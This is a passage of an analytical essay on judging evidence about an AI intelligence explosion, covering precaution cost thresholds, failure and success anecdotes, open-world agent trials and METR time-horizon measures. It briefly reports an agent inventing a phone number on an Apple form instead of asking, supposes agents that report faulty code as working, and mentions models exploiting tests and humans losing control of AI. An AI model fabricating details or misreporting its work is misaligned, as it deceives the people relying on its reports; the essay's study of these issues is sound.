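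The weaker claim about an intelligence explosion is easier to prove, but Thorstad points out that it makes the predicted disaster harder to prove. If AI becomes powerful more slowly, or ends up less powerful, it is harder to show that one system could dominate the world, that it could cause an existential catastrophe, and that people need to act now instead of leaving the problem to a better-informed generation.

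*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) draws a similar line between people who think AI will inevitably transform society and people who think it probably will. The first group has much more to prove. The burden of proof also varies among sceptics. A sceptic who says "I see no good reason to expect an explosion" needs little support, but one who says "progress will level off before AI can do research" is making a forecast and needs evidence for it.

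### A claim without a test

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, complains that nobody has said what would count as runaway AI or how to tell whether it is happening, which means no prediction about it can turn out to be wrong.

It is fair to object that undated claims can't be refuted. If someone says that an intelligence explosion will happen one day, nothing people observe in 2030 or 2050 can prove them wrong. "Progress will level off eventually" has the same defect, and it is also almost certainly true, since AI must reach physical limits at some point.

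It is less fair to more recent versions. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation, if research keeps paying off as well as their central estimates suggest and no other bottleneck appears. If a company fully automates its research and is only twice as fast two years later, something in that calculation was wrong. But they concede in a note that an explosion is tricky to define precisely, and they don't know how a measure of software progress should weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI. Their test also can't begin until research is fully automated, which is too late for anyone who has to decide now whether to prepare.

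### Shortcuts

People who doubt the danger often list alarms that came to nothing, such as the predictions of disaster from overpopulation. Such a list proves little unless it is compared with a list of ignored warnings that came true, like those about tobacco and leaded petrol. Ten false alarms could be ten out of twelve or ten out of a hundred, and only the proportion helps us judge the next alarm. Anyone looking for ten false alarms would find them in either case, so the list has a likelihood ratio of about 1. People who believe in the danger also choose their examples selectively when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but they have also been right, as they were about perpetual motion.

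A second shortcut is to point at who benefits. deBoer says vague talk of runaway AI is useful to journalists who want page views, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price. As with the companies' announcements, such motives make their word weaker evidence, but they don't make the claim false. Motives are also easy to allege on any side. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who has money in AI companies himself and accuses some of the executives warning about AI of wanting regulation that protects them from competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to a political ideology.

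Experts' worry deserves some weight, since they know the technology and some of them see results before the public does. But a survey can greatly overstate that worry if worried experts are more likely to reply. Fisher and Severini criticise an influential survey about human-level AI in which about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Only 31% of the people invited to take part replied. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 experts are worried, and that 60% of the worried ones reply but only 19% of the others. The survey receives 180 worried replies and 133 unworried ones, a 31% response rate, and reports that 58% of experts are worried when the true figure is 30%. Fisher and Severini add that forecasts of AI's long-term effects depend on beliefs about how technology develops in general, a subject in which computer scientists have no special training.

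"Exponentials continue" is the believers' favourite, and sceptics reply that every exponential is really the beginning of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The data often can't settle this. On the standard S-curve, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *L* grows at the rate

*k* × (1 − *x*/*L*)

where *k* is the rate of the pure exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still at 99% of the exponential rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is at 90%. With normal measurement error, nobody can tell the two curves apart at that stage, let alone say where the ceiling is. Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading advocate of S-curves, fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United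 States it has passed 90%.

### When a precaution pays

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes him and several members of Congress who opposed the bill because nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. People can act on a risk without believing that the harm will happen, as they do when they buy smoke alarms, but these opponents treated that belief as a requirement.

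A simple rule says when a precaution is worth its cost:

probability of the loss × share of the loss averted × size of the loss > cost

Suppose a scenario would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a measure would avert a fifth of it. The measure is then worth 200 units if the scenario happens and nothing otherwise.

| Cost of the measure | It pays if the scenario is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
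| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 250 | It never pays |

The two readers at 10% and 70% should both support the measures that cost 1 and 10. Their disagreement affects only the measures that cost 50 and 100, so it matters which of them has met the burden of proof only for those two. Requiring observed harm before acting amounts to setting a threshold near 100% for every row, including the first.

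The rule uses the probability of the loss, not the probability of the explosion. If an explosion has a 20% chance of happening, and a 25% chance of doing the damage in question if it does happen, the loss has a 5% chance. The measure that costs 10 then only just breaks even.

### How far high stakes go

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently. They argue that there is a coherent path to an explosion that fits the existing evidence, that the consequences could be extreme, and that it may be too late to act once it begins. They fear that AI capabilities would advance faster than society could adapt, that people would lose control of AI systems, and that a company or state with a large lead could escape the usual checks on its power. But they give no probability for the explosion, or for any of these outcomes if it happens. They also say it might turn out less badly, for example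 because AI could become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general, and because real-world experiments would still take time.

Without a probability of disaster, Chan and colleagues' argument can't support all their proposals equally well. War games and emergency plans cost little, so even a small chance of disaster justifies them. A limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period could delay medical cures, so justifying it requires a much higher probability. Chan and colleagues seem aware of this, as they mostly ask governments to consider such limits and prepare the tools for them. They also warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow down every company except its favourite.

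Their first priority is for governments to find out what is happening inside the companies, and this is where the argument is strongest. If the scenario has a 30% chance, taking the measure that costs 100 now has an expected value of 0.3 × 200 − 100 = −40, so doing nothing is better. But if the government can spend 1 to learn in time whether the scenario is coming true, it can take the measure only when it is needed. The expected value is then 0.3 × (200 − 100) − 1 = 29, or 14 if the warning comes too late half the time. With a reliable warning, the information is worth its cost at any probability above 1%.

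However, the warning is useless if the measure isn't ready. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate and the warning comes three months ahead, the government has collected information it can't use. This is the best reason for doing some of the slow work early. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping governments' options open, assumes only that there is a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight is needed.

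### Measures that pay either way

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They found that its claims about serious risks and about pacing as a remedy rest mostly on qualitative arguments. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, but they still want the government to prepare, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something worse, such as a ban on new data centres. That reason applies even if AI progress never speeds up much.

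Fist and colleagues set five criteria for measures that a government could take now. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harms;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
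- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion has the largest effect on the burden of proof. If a measure costs 10 but brings a benefit of 8 whatever happens, its net cost is 2, and the threshold in the example falls from 5% to 1%. If the benefit is 10 or more, the measure is worth taking even for someone who is sure that there will be no explosion. Better defences against hacking and pandemics, both among the 23 recommendations, plausibly meet this condition. Another recommendation is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. If a year of that funding averted 1% of a $1 trillion loss, it would be worth funding at any probability of an explosion above 0.84%. The 1% is a guess, but the threshold stays below 10% even if the true figure is ten times smaller.

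The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional rule for pacing. The government would define in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new applications of existing AI. People who expect no intelligence explosion can accept this rule more easily because they expect nobody to cross the threshold, though the rule would still burden them if the threshold were badly chosen.

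### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject calculations of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, like electricity or the internet, and that people will remain in control of it. They see no useful set of past cases for estimating catastrophic AI risk, as insurers have for car accidents, and no precise model, as poker players have in the rules of the game. Forecasters therefore give personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers can't reliably estimate the costs and benefits either.

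The probability estimates are poor, but a decision-maker can't avoid relying on one by declining to state it. A government that rejects the measure costing 1 is acting as if the probability were below 0.5%. The rule doesn't need a precise probability, only a judgement about whether it is above or below the threshold.

Their doubt about whether a policy would help at all is more damaging. Suppose there is a 30% chance that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would avert a fifth of the loss (200), and a 70% chance that it would add a tenth (100) by concentrating power. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100 = −10. The policy would do harm on average even if the explosion were certain, so more evidence for the explosion could not justify it.

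Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, through early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against attacks. Much of this overlaps with the recommendations of Fist and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion much more seriously. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct.

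The two groups' agreement does not extend to how widely powerful AI should spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour more competition and the release of models that anyone can download, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Fist and colleagues want tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft of models. Each group thinks its policy is sensible under uncertainty, but the policies conflict, and the choice between them depends heavily on how likely an intelligence explosion is.

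In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say a measure should need stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They have misuse in mind, where a company makes a tool and a criminal abuses it. The second condition fits automated AI research less well. If a company lets AI systems build their successors and loses control of them, the company is responsible, so restricting it is easier to justify.

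Building resilience also needs time, which an explosion would take away. Chan and colleagues give the example of an engineered virus. The virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one by one. AI could speed up the design of both the virus and the vaccine and still leave the defenders further behind. Resilience is therefore a good answer to rapid progress only if the defences are in place beforehand.

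### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The cost rule gives awkward results when the possible loss is very large. If the loss is a billion instead of 1,000, the measure that costs 100 is worth taking at a probability of one in two million. Counting human extinction as the loss of every future life can make the loss larger still, to the point where almost any scenario justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor note that calculations with infinite losses tend to lead to absurd conclusions.

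One objection to acting on a tiny chance of enormous harm is that the same reasoning supports the opposite policy. A long halt to AI research might prevent the discovery of a cure for some future plague, and the powers needed to enforce it might help a dictator to take over permanently. Nobody can say which of several one-in-a-million chances is the largest, so people can't use this reasoning to choose between the policies. The problem is much less serious at probabilities of several per cent, for which people can at least offer evidence.

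It therefore helps to redo the calculation with a loss that governments already plan for, such as a severe pandemic, and a probability that someone is prepared to defend. The calculation probably still supports company reporting, better security and emergency plans, but it supports a long worldwide halt only if the probability is high. It understates the danger if extinction is a real possibility, and some people will think it wrong to leave out future generations. They can include those generations, but their case for a halt then rests on a moral view about them as well as on evidence about AI.

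## What does a story about AI failing show?

Many people defend their view of an intelligence explosion with a story about something AI did or failed to do. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader who uses AI at work every day replied that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) mostly accepts the reader's experience. He thinks that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos, which it can't do. But his forecast only requires AI to become very good at AI research, which could then improve its other abilities. The reader's experience could be typical of office work and still be weak evidence against AI becoming very good at AI research.

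### How far one story moves the odds

A failure story is weak evidence even about the kind of task it describes. If AI agents can often complete a certain type of research task, some of their thousands of users will still see them fail, and people are more likely to retell a failure than a success. Suppose that a failure story circulates with probability 0.9 if agents can often do the task and 1.0 if they can't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so a reader who gave the claim that they can a 50% chance should lower that to about 47%.

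Ten such stories would lower the reader's probability that agents can often do the work to about 26% if the stories were independent, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. But like the companies' announcements about AI-written code, they are far from independent. Hearing no failure story would be much better evidence, because on these figures that has a 10% chance of happening if agents can often do the work and no chance if they can't.

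Stories of failure can spread even when nothing has failed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes how a self-described physics graduate student claimed the same day that the proof had a potentially fatal flaw, and how accounts with large followings shared the claim. A computer had checked the proof in the language Lean, and a day later the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the result. The critic continued to say that the code didn't prove the hypothesis. There was an audience for a failed proof, so the story was likely to circulate whether or not the proof was right.

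### What makes a story stronger

A story about AI failing is better evidence that AI can't do the work when the story would have been much less likely if AI could do it. This depends partly on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. That effort includes the budget, the instructions and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and memory.

| | Weak evidence that AI can't do the work | Stronger evidence |
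|---|---|---|
| Selection | Someone shared the failure because it was funny or alarming | The tester had promised to publish the result either way |
| Model | An old or free one | The best one available |
| Elicitation | One short instruction and no tools | A generous budget and a good scaffold |
| Attempts | One failure, with no count of successes | Many attempts, all reported |
| Cause | Unknown | The tester found out what went wrong and ruled out problems with the set-up |

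Repetition helps the most, provided the attempts can fail independently. If an agent succeeds half the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. If it succeeds once in twenty attempts, the chance is about 60%. Ten straight failures are therefore about 600 times as likely at the lower success rate. But if a website blocked the agent every time with a test meant to keep out bots, the tester has in effect observed one failure, which may have nothing to do with the agent's research ability.

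### Success stories

One honest success proves that something is possible, and no single failure can disprove that. But the success doesn't show that the AI system is reliable, and hidden failures can make the system look far more reliable than it is. Suppose that an agent completes a hard task once in twenty attempts on average, and that a company tries fifty times. The company has a 92% chance of getting at least one success to announce. An agent that succeeds half the time would almost certainly produce one too, so the announcement barely helps outsiders tell the two agents apart. If they knew that the company had tried only once, the success would be much stronger evidence for the better agent, which is ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt.

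Some success stories contain nothing outsiders can check. In an interview reported in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel recalls an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee cited inside information but refused to say whether it was a new model or a test result. The employee may well know something important, but a listener can't tell whether the prediction reflects that knowledge or ordinary optimism.

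Companies also vary in how much they release with a result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) compares three results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. For two of them, the company released the AI's output for experts to work through. For the third, on the existence of Yang-Mills theory (a mathematical framework that physicists rely on), it withheld a 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Mathematicians complained that such secrecy risks creating an illusion of progress. The number of failed attempts before a valid proof doesn't affect its validity, but it does determine how soon to expect another proof.

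### Turning anecdotes into evidence

Researchers have begun to run single, realistic trials carefully enough that the results are better evidence than an anecdote. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call these trials open-world evaluations and describe them along five dimensions in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services. The task would take a person days or weeks. Each evaluation has only one or a few tasks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The evaluators mainly study the logs of what the agent did, instead of averaging scores. A trial need not meet every criterion. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which Claude built a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, although Claude worked in a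 closed environment.

They see these trials as a complement to benchmarks, the large sets of automatically graded tasks that companies usually report. Benchmarks can overstate ability because a task precise enough to grade automatically can also be used for training. Benchmarks can also understate ability because agents get stuck on incidental obstacles, and because nobody can afford to spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks.

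In their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the certificates, forms and privacy policy. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

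People had to step in five times. Four of these were because of Apple's rules or a software crash. Only the fifth was avoidable, when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, instead of asking, which could be seen in the logs but not from the outcome alone. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch does nothing.

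A writer could tell an accurate story about this trial in which an AI loses its login details and gives Apple a fake phone number, or an equally accurate one in which it makes and submits an app for $25. The full record supports the narrower conclusion that in early 2026 an agent could get a simple app published with very little help. One success is much weaker evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of such attempts is only three times as likely to produce it as an agent that succeeds in 30%. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantial objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

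Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for such trials:

1. State which ability the trial measures and what a success would imply.
2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, so that someone notices problems such as the invented phone number early.
5. Do dry runs to find faults in the set-up.
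6. Report the cost together with the result.

The reactions to the C compiler show why the first recommendation matters. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional standards. They disagreed more about what the project was supposed to measure than about what Claude had built. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published trial of this kind lacked a clear definition of the ability under test, a record of human help, public logs or a proper account of costs.

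They also admit that these trials have serious limits. Other researchers can't repeat them exactly, partly because the internet changes and an agent may later find the answer online. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of different agents, so the trials can't be used to rank models. Judging the results takes experts a lot of time, and even they may miss things in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. An app store is also very different from an AI laboratory, though the group plans to test the automation of AI research in a later trial.

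### Failing alone and helping a team

Even a careful trial in which an agent fails at AI research may not be evidence about how fast AI will progress. Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that people should not forecast the speed of AI progress from how well AI does research on its own. Research involves taste and the ability to come up with good ideas, which nobody knows how to train well, but it also involves many tasks that AI can take over while people supply the ideas. AI can turn instructions into code, look for bugs, start and monitor experiments, and point out odd results. Each of these shortens the time between having an idea and learning whether it works.

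Paleka thinks these tasks are also easier to train for, because companies can often generate many examples with a clear measure of success, or record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. He expects large gains from this without any new invention in machine learning. A company could therefore speed up its research a great deal while its agents still fail at complete projects.

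METR's study of Anthropic is a good test of this argument. METR attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI, although people still supplied the most important ideas. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says research taste is the main reason AI companies still need human researchers. Someone who saw that AI was weak at independent research and concluded that it couldn't speed up progress would probably have been wrong. However, the study covers only one company, and its estimate is very uncertain.

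The same failure can be strong evidence about one claim and weak evidence about another, so Paleka's "nothing" goes too far. Suppose the best available agent fails at a research project in a fair test. Such a failure might happen 5% of the time if AI could already do all AI research, and 95% of the time if it couldn't. The failure is then strong evidence against full automation, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. But the agent might still fail 90% of the time if AI were doubling the speed of human researchers, compared with 95% if AI weren't helping much. The failure then hardly counts against acceleration, because the ratio is about 0.95.

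The failure could also help predict how much AI can speed up research. If choosing hypotheses and interpreting results take up 20% of the time between an idea and its result, and AI can't help with them, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of five. The cause of the failure matters too, because an agent that failed by choosing a dull question may still be an excellent assistant, while one that writes faulty code and reports that it works will slow a team down.

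### How the stories have aged

Failure stories about AI tend to go out of date quickly. In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues recall that in February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in one part of a Pokémon game for nearly 80 hours. A few months later, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, and Claude lost money through poor planning, made-up facts and excessive discounts. In a follow-up with newer models, the shop reportedly made a profit every week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked the agent into giving everything away.

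Claims about AI's limits in mathematics have become outdated even faster. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) traces them year by year. In 2023 people said that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that it could barely solve any problems from a school competition. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 it was solving open problems, though people suspected that nobody had tried hard to solve them or that similar solutions already existed. By the autumn it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

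Software provides a similar case. Ege Erdil, then at Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer for its article *When AI starts writing itself* that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software tasks on its own. The article appeared shortly after the release of GPT-5, so the remark dates from the second half of 2025. About a year later, OpenAI's agents were handling well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Erdil was badly wrong about the pace, at least if "very far" meant more than a year. He also said that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder than simple software tasks, and nothing has refuted that.

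Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. Erdil questions whether better AI could keep making much more efficient use of a fixed amount of computing power and data through many rounds of improvement. His doubt no longer depends on whether AI can write software.

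Paul Christiano helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He says his most obvious forecasting mistake was expecting slower progress, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Patel, the podcast's host, has made the same mistake. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But forecasters have also expected faster progress than occurred, as Kokotajlo's group did on most of its measures for 2025.

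A list of outdated claims about AI's failures can mislead in the same way as a list of false alarms, because people choose the examples. AI has improved fastest in mathematics, so mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly failures disappear elsewhere. Some sceptical predictions have held up well. In his interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson had correctly answered that it would be one more benchmark that AI had passed.

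A failure story therefore becomes weaker evidence as it ages, at a rate that depends on the task. Christiano cites a test based on freelance jobs that take about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%. An AI system given one of these jobs would almost certainly have failed a year ago and would probably still fail today. But someone who remembers only last year's failure could underestimate the current success rate by a factor of twenty.

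### From mathematics to AI research

Patel and Christiano take the results in mathematics as a sign of what could soon happen in AI research. Patel argues that AI has succeeded in mathematics by working with great persistence on well-defined problems and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks this ability is worth even more in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, and solving problems is only part of that. An AI company mainly wants methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, and it can use a method without knowing why it works.

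Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, and Patel argues that many of the necessary ideas were already known. This is suggestive, but it relies on hindsight. Once people know which ideas belong together, the path to a discovery looks much shorter than it did to those who had to choose among thousands of combinations.

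Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. This is a good answer if AI research mostly requires solving problems that people have already defined. It is less convincing for full automation, which would also require AI to decide which problems are worth solving.

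Christiano makes a more cautious version of the same comparison. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had brought. He asks what would happen if machine learning progressed as quickly. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but says it also attracts far more attention and investment because companies badly want to automate it.

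The most common reply is that a machine can check a proof. An agent can try a thousand approaches, use Lean to reject those with errors, and keep the one that works. A company can then train models on the results. An idea for training a better model has no such checker, so someone has to run an experiment, which may take days of computing and can give an ambiguous result.

Proofs are harder to check than this reply suggests, though. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) separates three questions about a proof: whether each step follows, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and whether the result matters. A computer can settle only the first. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with complete Lean proofs, and four weeks later experts were still disputing whether one of the formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did. The proofs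 came to 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people had to examine came to only 55.6 kilobytes but included 218 definitions written specially for these results. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

AI research mixes automatic checks with human judgement. A computer can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, but people have to judge whether a higher score on some test means a more useful model or only one that has learned to exploit the test. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, argues that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat. Patel proposes several measures that he thinks are hard to fake, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or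 whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity. He also points out that advances in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for images.

Suppose that AI proposes 1,000 ideas for improving a model, that only one of them works, and that each bad idea has a 5% chance of passing an experiment. About 50 bad ideas will pass the first round along with the good one, so an idea that passes has only a 2% chance of being good. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean would have rejected every faulty proof. But retesting the ideas that passed is likely to leave only two or three bad ones, and a third round will probably remove those as well. The extra rounds add only about 5% to the number of experiments.

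Random noise is therefore a manageable problem if experiments are easy to repeat. A flawed measure is much worse, because an idea that scores well only because of the flaw will pass every round. A flawed measure can also reject a good idea. Patel's interview *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, who was right to put the sun at the centre, but whose model of the planets was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one. It took decades of further work to show that his idea was better. If the next major advance in AI also looks worse than existing methods at first, an automated search that keeps only the highest-scoring ideas could discard it.

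The forecasts that people draw from all this differ widely, and they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Erdil | 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% chance of the same |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
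| Christiano | About a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow |

The figure for Christiano comes from Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Infobae also reports that on a related question, whether AI progress would keep accelerating, he went from 50% to about two thirds in two months, while warning that the data deserved little confidence. His odds roughly doubled, from 1:1 to 2:1, so he treated everything he had learned in those months, including the results in mathematics and computer science and METR's report on Anthropic, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. A reader who started at 10% and gave the same evidence the same weight would now be at about 18%.

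## What do tests of AI agents on research tasks show?

Patel and Christiano predict what AI will do in AI research partly from what it has done in mathematics. A more direct approach is to give AI agents research tasks and grade what they produce. Researchers have done this in three main ways.

| Kind of test | Who grades the work | What a good result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
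| Verifiable tasks | A program, using a fixed measure | Agents can make progress towards a goal that people have defined | Agents can choose a good goal, or the measure captures what matters |
| Blind peer review | Conference reviewers who don't know which papers an AI wrote | An agent's paper can pass as acceptable research | Agents do this reliably, or the findings are correct |
| Shadow evaluations | Researchers who have already worked on the same unpublished question | An agent can take a real research question through to a convincing answer | How often agents would succeed with other questions |

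### Tasks that a program can grade

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon at a success rate of 50%. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 16 hours, the agent succeeds at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. It fails at half of 16-hour tasks, so someone who hands it two days of work can't rely on the result.

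Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of more than ten hours.

As horizons grow, the estimates get worse, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, one more success or failure can roughly double or halve an agent's estimated horizon. On the curve above, an agent that solves eight out of ten 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 64 hours, compared with 37 hours if it solves seven and 144 hours if it solves nine. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,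 that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Estimated time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. Horizons estimated from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, have doubled at a similar speed to METR's in recent years, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's. The growth rate is therefore probably more trustworthy than the number of hours. A forecast of when agents will reach a particular horizon, such as the one in *AI 2027*, depends on both.

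Some verifiable tasks are much closer to what AI companies do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, survey several of them:

- In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to improve small language models by training them further, and a program scores the models on sets of questions.
- In the NanoGPT speedrun, the goal is to train a small language model to a given quality as fast as possible. The company Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 that its agents had beaten the human baseline.
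- In Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, a team of agents looks for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The agents did better than human researchers in a limited comparison.

These results are strong evidence that agents can do useful AI research once people have chosen the problem and the measure of success. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note, however, that the claim does not appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models' capabilities and safety.

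The results are much weaker evidence about open-ended research, where nobody supplies the measure. Their value as evidence also depends on whether a high score means good work. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers want it to measure. In SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software, a program checks whether the agent's change passes the project's tests. But METR reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain such projects would not merge many of the changes that pass. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read or cause problems elsewhere.

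Suppose one agent passes 80% of the tasks and maintainers would accept half of its passing changes, while another passes 70% and maintainers would accept three quarters. The first agent scores higher, but maintainers would accept only 40% of its attempts, compared with about 53% of the second agent's.

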